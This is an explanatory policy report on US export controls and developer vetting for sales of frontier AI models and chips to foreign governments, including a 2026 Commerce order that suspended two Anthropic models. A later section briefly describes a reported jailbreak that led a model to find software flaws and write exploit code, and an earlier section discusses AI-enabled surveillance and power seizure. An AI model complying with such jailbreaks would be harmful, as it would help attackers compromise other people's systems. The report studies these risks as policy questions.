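# How AI developers and the US government decide which foreign governments may buy frontier AI and computing power

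## What governments buy, from whom, and who can refuse

A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and most other governments that want one have to get it from them. Some buy subscriptions for their civil servants. Others order thousands of AI chips and build data centers at home to house them. A sovereign customer is a foreign government, or a company it owns or controls, that makes such purchases. It may buy the use of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) or compute (the chips and data centers that train and run such models).

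Supply is concentrated enough that a refusal would harm the government refused. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90 percent of the relevant computing power, and that the cost of keeping up with the best models multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. Very few governments could respond to a refusal by building their own frontier model.

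### From a subscription to the model itself

The products differ most in how much control they give the buyer. Hosted access gives very little. The developer or its cloud partner keeps the model files, and the customer sends questions and receives answers over a network. A ministry that buys hosted access gets only an account, and the developer can close that account or change the model behind it. The US government can also intervene. After a US license order in June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the country that produces a model can withdraw access within days, even from allies.

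A government-wide chatbot is hosted access on a larger scale, and the government gets some say over its content. OpenAI lists Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the first members of a program that offers ChatGPT and related tools across whole education systems. In Estonia it has also piloted a student version that follows the local curriculum. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which sets out OpenAI's policy, allows localization to affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. Where local law forces an omission, the chatbot's answer must show the user what kind of information is missing and why. The policy also rules out mass surveillance and persecution. These are OpenAI's promises about its own product, and an outsider would have to test the national versions to know whether they hold.

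Buyers who rent computing power can use it to train or run models of their choice, but the owner of the chips can end the lease. Gulf states also lease out computing power. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, is to supply dedicated infrastructure to the Canadian developer Cohere by the last quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East*.

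A data center on the buyer's own soil brings the machines under local law and within physical reach of the host state. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, and one of them has officials using its models to check permit and certificate applications against government rules, beginning with food imports. The work runs on chips inside the UAE through OpenAI's local inference service, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports. (Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training.)

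Hosting a model locally gives a government less control than it may seem to. *Sovereign AI* (2025) defines sovereignty to include ownership of data centers and computing equipment, chip fabrication, control over the interfaces, and a model that behaves in line with national law and culture. By that standard, a government whose officials use OpenAI's models in a local data center still depends heavily on OpenAI. Local hosting also creates a risk for the seller. A chip must load a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to run it, so local inference puts a copy of them in a foreign country, even if that copy is protected. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer.

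A government that owns chips outright can run any model it can obtain, train new ones, or let someone else use the chips. After delivery, the seller's only leverage is its control over spare parts, software updates and future sales. Diversion therefore becomes a concern, meaning that the chips, or access to them, may pass to someone the seller or the US government did not approve.

Holding a model's weights gives a government the fullest access. The leading American developers keep the weights of their strongest models private, so a government that wants weights mostly turns to companies that publish them. Humain is to host open-weight models from the American start-up Reflection AI on Saudi infrastructure, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in releasing open-weight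 models.

A buyer that wants that independence gets a less capable model. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could break through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the task once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so six or seven times in ten.

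The scale from subscription to weights is rough, because weights are useless without chips to run them on, and chips are much less useful without a good model. A government that has both can keep running the model without anyone's continuing permission.

### Who the buyer is

The simplest sovereign customer is a ministry or an army. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which leads the permit project, is an example. A seller dealing with either knows who will use the product and roughly for what. If the customer is an army, the seller also knows that some uses may involve force.

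The largest Gulf orders come through companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025. The fund now holds 51 percent, and the state oil company Saudi Aramco holds the other 49 percent after a deal that closed in November 2026, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Humain, based in Riyadh, builds data centers, sells cloud services and develops an Arabic language model, ALLaM. It hopes to become a leading global exporter of AI.

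Qai, based in Doha, is a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, describes a company that will build and run AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad and give others access to computing power. Humain and Qai are therefore resellers as well as buyers, so anyone who approves a sale to them is also, in part, approving their future customers.

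G42, in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify because it has private American shareholders but a chairman who holds senior government posts. It began in 2018 under the Royal Group of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. The state investor Mubadala took a stake in 2020, followed by the American investment firm Silver Lake in 2021 and Microsoft in 2024. G42 has rarely disclosed the size of investments in its shares. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the company. He is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and Fortune (2024) identified him as the UAE's national security adviser. A vetting process would probably have to treat G42 as a sovereign customer.

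Governments also invest in ventures that are otherwise private. The asset manager Brookfield (2025) announced a $20 billion joint venture with the state-backed company Qai for AI infrastructure in Qatar and selected other markets. Whoever vets an order from that venture has to decide how much state ownership makes a buyer a state customer.

In the last arrangement, an American company runs a data center in the foreign country and sells computing capacity to its government. The chips are exported but remain American-owned. The company controls access to the data center and is accountable under US law for what happens inside.

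### One order and its vetoes

Five parties can stop a sale of frontier AI or computing power to a foreign government: the developer of the model, the cloud company that hosts it, the chip maker, the US government, and the country where the machines will be installed. The main US government office involved is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. It applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which forbid some exports unless BIS grants an export license for the particular shipment.

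In a hypothetical order, a country with no frontier AI developer of its own wants a national chatbot in its own language, built on an American model, and 10,000 advanced AI chips for a new domestic data center. The digital ministry signs the contract for the chatbot, and a state-owned company signs for the chips, which it will own and run.

| Step | Who must agree | What the buyer can do after a refusal |
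|---|---|---|
| The ministry starts using the model over a network | The developer; the cloud company, if the contract runs through one; the US government, if it has put that model under license | Try another developer, or use an open-weight model |
| The ministry asks for a localized version | The developer | Use the standard version |
| The company orders 10,000 chips | The chip maker; BIS, if the EAR require a license for that country and buyer | Rent compute abroad, or look for chips that need no license |
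| The company builds the data center | The host state, which controls land, power and permits | Build in another country |
| The chatbot moves onto the new chips | The developer; the cloud company, if it runs the service; the US government, if the move needs a license; the state-owned company, as owner of the machines | Keep using the chatbot from abroad |
| The company rents spare capacity to a third party | BIS, if the license limits who may use the chips; the chip maker, if its contract does | Leave the capacity idle, or offer it to a user the terms allow |

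Different companies sell the chatbot and the chips in the order. The developer may agree to supply the chatbot without knowing about the chips, and the chip maker has no particular reason to ask about the chatbot. A BIS license permits a sale but doesn't require it, so a developer can still turn down a customer the US government has cleared.

The host state's veto matters little in this example because the host state is also the buyer. It matters more when a government rents machines in a third country, or when an American cloud company wants to build abroad and needs land and electricity.

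An AI developer can close a government's account at any time after the sale, while a chip maker mostly loses its chance to refuse once the chips are delivered. This is one reason to expect closer checks before selling chips than before selling subscriptions.

### Why a seller might refuse

The concern is partly that chips or weights may reach a rival state, and partly that the buyer may use them against its own people. With strong AI, a government could search far more messages and camera footage than its police could read or watch, filter what a national chatbot tells people about their rulers, and coerce people more effectively. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the threat of protest as one thing that forces a state to respond to its people, and argues that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government.

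Another concern is that AI could help a few people take or keep power. Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can stall, refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems could do enough of their work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate, and a small group might seize power with little help, possibly even in an established democracy. This concern is about what more advanced systems could do, which is far beyond checking food import permits. But chips are general-purpose, and those a government buys today may still be in use when better models arrive. The concern therefore applies more to sales of compute and weights than to subscriptions.

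### Why sellers want to say yes

Developers have spent enormous sums and need enough customers to recover them. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described global expansion as one key to making OpenAI's investments pay off. The Abu Dhabi agreements fit that description. One is a five-year arrangement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE.

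Gulf states also have capital to invest. Around the time of those signings, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. OpenAI also expects countries that join OpenAI for Countries, its program for governments, to invest in its Stargate data center project (OpenAI, 2025). A developer may then have to vet a customer whose state is also its investor, and that investment probably sometimes affects the decision.

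Cheap energy is a more practical reason for AI developers to look to Saudi Arabia, especially if they are short of power at home. The country has plentiful gas and sunshine, and Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of data center capacity there by 2030, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

The products may also do good. In 2026, OpenAI widened its offers to governments to include education, health, disaster response and cybersecurity. The case for selling these products does not depend entirely on the merits of the buying government, because a student or patient under an authoritarian government gains as much from a good tutor or a better clinic as anyone else does, and would be among those harmed by a refusal.

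The remaining reason is competition with China. OpenAI has argued that its expansion abroad helps the United States counter Chinese influence, on the reasoning that buyers whom American companies turn away will go to Chinese ones. Gulf buyers have had to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said "We cannot work with both sides" to explain why the company would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers.

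The strength of the argument depends on what China can supply. It is strong for open-weight models, which a government can simply download, though they are somewhat less capable. For advanced chips, it depends on how many chips Chinese makers can spare for export, which is much harder to know.

A sale that both sides want must still pass several checks. The legal ones come first, because a prohibition makes the rest irrelevant. US export law must allow the chips to be exported and the foreign government to use the model. The developer then applies its own list of countries and any ownership test, which excludes customers based on who owns them, wherever they operate. The buyer's form of government and human rights record come next, to the extent that anyone considers them, followed by the security conditions on the sale. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all won approvals, and their cases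 offer some evidence of which checks made a difference.

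## Checking whether US export law lets the chips go

An exporter with an order for AI chips first classifies the chips, then looks up the destination country, traces who owns the buyer, and checks the names of everyone involved and what they plan to do with the chips. If any of these steps shows that a license is required, the exporter looks for an exception and, if none applies, applies to BIS for a license.

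The result of this check depends on the shipment date. BIS changed its chip rules in January, July and November 2026 and issued guidance on them in May. The November changes took effect on the 19th but may not be final, because BIS is taking public comments on them until January 19, 2027.

### Classifying the chip

The EAR give each controlled product a classification number. AI chips above set performance levels fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. A series of ".z" entries covers other equipment with such chips inside. All of these are "advanced computing items" under the EAR. Within the classes, ".a" marks the more powerful chips and ".b" the less powerful ones. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) treats equipment containing an ".a" chip the same as the chip itself, so a buyer gains nothing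 by ordering finished servers.

The main measure of a chip's power is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. An order of 10,000 H200s has a total TPP of about 158 million. Regulators use TPP to classify single chips and to set limits for whole data centers and countries.

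Making a chip abroad rarely takes it out of US jurisdiction. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the EAR also cover foreign-made chips that are the direct product of certain US technology or software. For advanced computing items, that provision applies to shipments anywhere in the world, and the November rule kept it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). US jurisdiction also continues after the first sale, so sending a chip on to another country, or transferring it to a new user in the same country, may require a separate license.

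### Looking up the destination

The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, which are listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. A:5 contains most of the United States' close allies, and A:6 is a smaller favored group that includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan. The D groups are based on specific concerns: D:1 is for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can be in several groups at once, as Israel is in both A:6 and D:4.

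Since November 19, an exporter has needed a license to send advanced computing items to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. This restores an older requirement, which left out countries also in A:5 or A:6. The rule also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. In those five countries, a buyer headquartered in the United States can still receive chips without a license if the exporter reports the sale.

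Most of these groups are older than the AI boom, and they can trigger a license requirement for reasons unrelated to AI. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in D:3 and D:4 but not in D:1 or D:5. Buyers there need a license for AI chips because their country is on a list about missiles. The UAE was in the same two groups until July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5 but kept the license requirement for UAE buyers it has not approved.

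### Tracing the parent company

Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a license to export advanced computing items to any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer operates. Without this rule, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a favored country and buy its chips there.

Some exporters later doubted whether this headquarters rule still applied. BIS had moved it to another part of the EAR in January 2025, as part of a larger rule that it stopped enforcing four months later. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the requirement predated the larger rule and had never lapsed. BIS added that, until further notice, legitimate data center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

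In practice, the seller has to do the checking. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, Wise (2026) advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Lawyers writing on Mondaq also recommend reviewing past sales, because the BIS guidance points companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may signal closer enforcement.

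The headquarters rule is based on the country of a company's ultimate parent, so state-owned and private Saudi companies get the same result. Humain passes because both of its owners are Saudi. A subsidiary of a Chinese company fails whether its parent is state-owned or private.

### Screening names and uses

A buyer in a favored country with an acceptable parent company may still be on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations that can't receive some or all US goods without a license. The exporter has to check every party to the sale against the list. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a company that broke no export rule may be listed for training AI models on behalf of Chinese parties if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

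Subsidiaries complicate the search. In 2025 BIS issued a rule extending such restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the rule for a year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). That year ended in November 2026, so an exporter now has to check whether the rule is back in force before clearing a subsidiary that isn't itself listed.

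The EAR also restrict certain uses, whoever the buyer is, including nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and, for some countries, military and military-intelligence work. Under the November rule, an exporter also needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips. The rule applies worldwide, so exports to a data center in Norway could need a license because of the data center's customers.

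### Getting permission

A license exception in the EAR lets companies export items under certain conditions without asking BIS to approve each sale, although some exceptions require notice or records. The November rule removed several exceptions for advanced computing items and kept one for chip manufacturing. Exporting chips for a government's national data center will therefore often require a license.

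BIS's power to grant or refuse an export license comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the President regulate exports to protect national security and support US foreign policy and economic aims, and directs the President to work mainly through the Commerce Department, as GAO, Congress's audit office, explains. The act also exempts export rules from the usual period of advance notice and comment, which helps explain how they can change so often.

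BIS decides license applications together with other agencies, usually the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The reviewers usually have a review policy to follow, because the EAR set one for many combinations of product and destination. Under a presumption of approval, the agencies grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why they should grant it. A case-by-case review has no presumption either way.

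The broadest test for advanced computing items is whether an export could strengthen a country's military in a way that destabilizes its region, according to eCFR's *Regional stability* (section text as of June 2026). More specific policies, such as the presumption of denial for most exports to D:5 countries, take precedence where they apply.

BIS generally does not publish its decisions on individual applications. Outsiders learn of approvals mainly when a company or an official announces them, and they rarely learn of refusals or the reasons for either decision.

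The agency that issues a rule may not have written it. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's coordinating body for security policy, had written and directed it. Treasury usually has little part in chip licensing. A foreign government that wants to be treated differently may do better to approach the White House than BIS.

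### The AI Diffusion Rule

For eighteen months, the printed regulations on AI chips differed from the government's actual policy. The difference arose from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule required a license for the most powerful chips everywhere in the world and sorted destinations into three tiers.

Exports to a short list of close allies had a presumption of approval, while exports to D:5 countries and Macau had a presumption of denial. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200 chips. Applications below the cap had a presumption of approval, and BIS was to refuse any above it. Some governments could get their caps doubled by giving assurances to the United States. The order of 10,000 chips for a national data center would have used a fifth of a standard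 cap.

The rule also introduced a control on model weights. Exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, would have required a license for every destination, with a presumption of denial for users based outside the allied list. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved.

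The caps and the weight control never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But the press release did not amend the regulation, and the worldwide license requirement and the caps were still in the EAR in June 2026.

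During this period, a Norwegian ministry didn't in practice need a license for a single H200, although the regulations as written required one. BIS was enforcing the requirement only for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The July 2026 Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* states this policy and keeps a separate requirement for the UAE.

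Under this arrangement, exporters could mostly act as if the rule had been repealed, but a company that shipped without a license was relying on the government's promise not to enforce a rule that was still in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury says exporters were left to judge the risk themselves. The confusion over the headquarters rule had the same cause. The November 2026 rule deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

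### Chips for China

China is in D:5, and until 2026 BIS reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips there with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this on January 15 for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which covers chips up to about the level of the H200. BIS reviews applications for these chips case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

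Several of the conditions protect US customers. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports to China must not delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips for US users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.

An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to share model weights trained on the chips with users not listed in the application.

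BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, but that estimate doesn't show how many chips the agency meant to let through. The case-by-case policy was still in the EAR in June, and Morrison Foerster does not list it among the November rule's changes, so it probably still applies.

The case-by-case policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An H200 for a company in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, while the same chip for that company's subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. Moving the purchase abroad therefore now makes a license for this class of chip harder for a Chinese buyer to get. BIS did not explain the difference in treatment when it made the rule.

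### Export promotion and Congress

The US government also promotes AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell chips, models and applications abroad as one package. Under the order, each group must name its target countries and comply with export controls, so companies in the program still need any required export licenses. The order's requirements for proposals do not mention the customer's form of government or human rights record.

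The review policies specific to advanced computing items don't mention them either. They sort applications by the chip, the destination and where the buyer is headquartered, so a democracy and a monarchy in the same Country Group start from the same legal position. Other provisions of the EAR do address human rights.

Congress has taken more interest in a legal gap involving the remote use of chips. The Export Control Reform Act covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands, but a chip stays where it is when a foreign customer rents time on it over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over such access. The November rule addresses the same problem indirectly, by requiring a license for the chips that go into the data center rather than for the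 sale of computing time.

### Four buyers

Suppose four customers each order 10,000 H200 chips from an American exporter in December 2026. None is on the Entity List, plans a forbidden use, or will rent computing power to Chinese companies. Their countries are in the same groups now as in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

| Buyer | Country Groups of the destination | Ultimate parent | Does the exporter need a license? | How BIS would review it |
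|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian ministry | A:1 to A:5 | Norway | No | No review |
| Saudi state company | D:3, D:4 | Saudi Arabia | Yes, because of D:4 | Probably case by case |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm | A:6 | China | Yes, because of the parent and, since November, because of Singapore | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese state body | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 | China | Yes, because of D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Case by case if the sale meets the January conditions; otherwise a presumption of denial |

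The Norwegian order is the only one that can go ahead without BIS approval, and it would need approval if the ministry's data center began renting significant capacity to Chinese companies and the exporter knew of the plan. The November rule changed little for the Singapore subsidiary, since the headquarters rule already applied. But a purely Singaporean buyer, which needed no license in practice before November, needs one now.

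If the chip were more powerful than the H200, the Chinese state body would also face a presumption of denial. The ministry's position would stay the same, and the Saudi company would still need a license.

The Saudi order is the hardest to predict. Saudi Arabia is neither embargoed nor favored, and the rules give little guidance on how to decide. US officials therefore have the most room to weigh other factors, such as security promises or relations between the two governments.

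## Checking whether a foreign government may use the model at all

Until June 2026, a ministry that wanted to use an American chatbot over the internet had little reason to think about US export law. BIS treated hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers, as outside its rules. In a 2014 advisory opinion, BIS said that a company does not export software when customers use it online without downloading it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS had taken the same position in 2009 and 2011, and the cloud industry came to rely on it.

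The Commerce Department departed from this practice on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to block all foreigners, wherever they were, from using two of them. It lifted the order 18 days later, but US officials continued to influence who gets the most capable models, mostly through private letters and requests.

### Project Glasswing

The dispute arose because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws in software. In early April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the model so that they could repair their own code before attackers had similar tools. Within two months the organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

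At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials cited security and computing power. Anthropic needed no license to go ahead, but it had only just begun to repair its relations with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models without conditions.

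On June 2, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. It said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, and did not mention the earlier objection. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, none of which is in the Gulf. Eight are in Western Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

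Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favors utilities and software companies over ministries, but Anthropic also offered access to public bodies. The European Union received its offer in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

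### The executive order of June 2

On the day of the expansion, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

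Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Both steps are voluntary. The order does not define "trusted partner" or specify whether a foreign government can be one.

The order also rules out using these provisions to require a license for releasing AI models. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that this clause does not address export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for such controls. Commerce used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

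### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore covered foreign ministries and state-owned companies, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees in California.

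In June 2026, a foreign buyer's country made no difference to whether Anthropic could give it access to Fable 5. Anthropic could not let a Norwegian ministry use the model, even though the ministry could in practice buy H200 chips without a license.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Checking users at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated systems, which foreign staff may use without opening an Anthropic account.

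Lawyers call the document an "is informed" letter because BIS uses it to inform one company that it needs a license for something the general rules may not require one for. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. The letters are private and take effect without public comment.

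They also involve fewer officials than an ordinary license decision. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and did not need one. Commerce could thus cut off every foreign customer without the formal agreement of the other departments that normally review an application to sell chips to a single customer.

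### What the government knew

An administration official told Axios that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, that is, found a way around its safeguards. The official said that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

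David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak was serious enough to make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

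Anthropic gave more detail on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

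Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result is specific, and the company reviewed the evidence with both Amazon and the government. If it is right, the order denied foreigners help they could already get elsewhere. The tests do not rule out a worse jailbreak. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal one eventually, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities.

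Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and that this work was the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is therefore unclear which assessment justified the order.

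### Is using a model online an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a section of the EAR on goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreigner.

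Both grounds also require an export. The model's weights are the easiest thing to treat as an export because they are the technology itself. Users of hosted access never receive the weights, so Rozenshtein concludes that a control on them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. If a government wants the model on chips in its own country, however, a copy of the weights does cross the border, so Commerce would probably have a stronger case for stopping that arrangement than for stopping hosted access.

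Commerce might instead treat the model's answers as exports. The EAR control information needed to develop or use certain items, and instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. But in its letter, Commerce did not identify any controlled item that the models helped make or use. A ban on all use also covers many harmless answers, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the dangerous ones.

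The letter treated access to the models as a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the term considerably, because users see neither the weights nor the code, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. The government could reply that a rival laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

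The Harvard essay responds that a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the EAR do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens the government's position, because Congress would have less reason to grant BIS power over remote use if BIS already had it.

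Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. In that case, Commerce could send another developer a similar letter without knowing whether the first was lawful.

### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days nobody outside Anthropic could use it, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government seems to have found it easier to trust a short list of users than to trust safeguards that had to hold against everyone.

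Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved US organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, domestic and foreign. The foreign partners were therefore still waiting after the license requirement ended.

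### GPT-5.6 and the private framework

OpenAI faced similar pressure without receiving an order. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began by giving about 20 partners access on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

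In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. After CAISI did more testing, OpenAI scheduled a general release for July 9.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. The official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies need no such permission and decide for themselves when and how to release their models. Review is indeed voluntary under the executive order, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of a model if they don't follow the process in the order. A developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products in one evening would have good reason to treat a request almost as a command.

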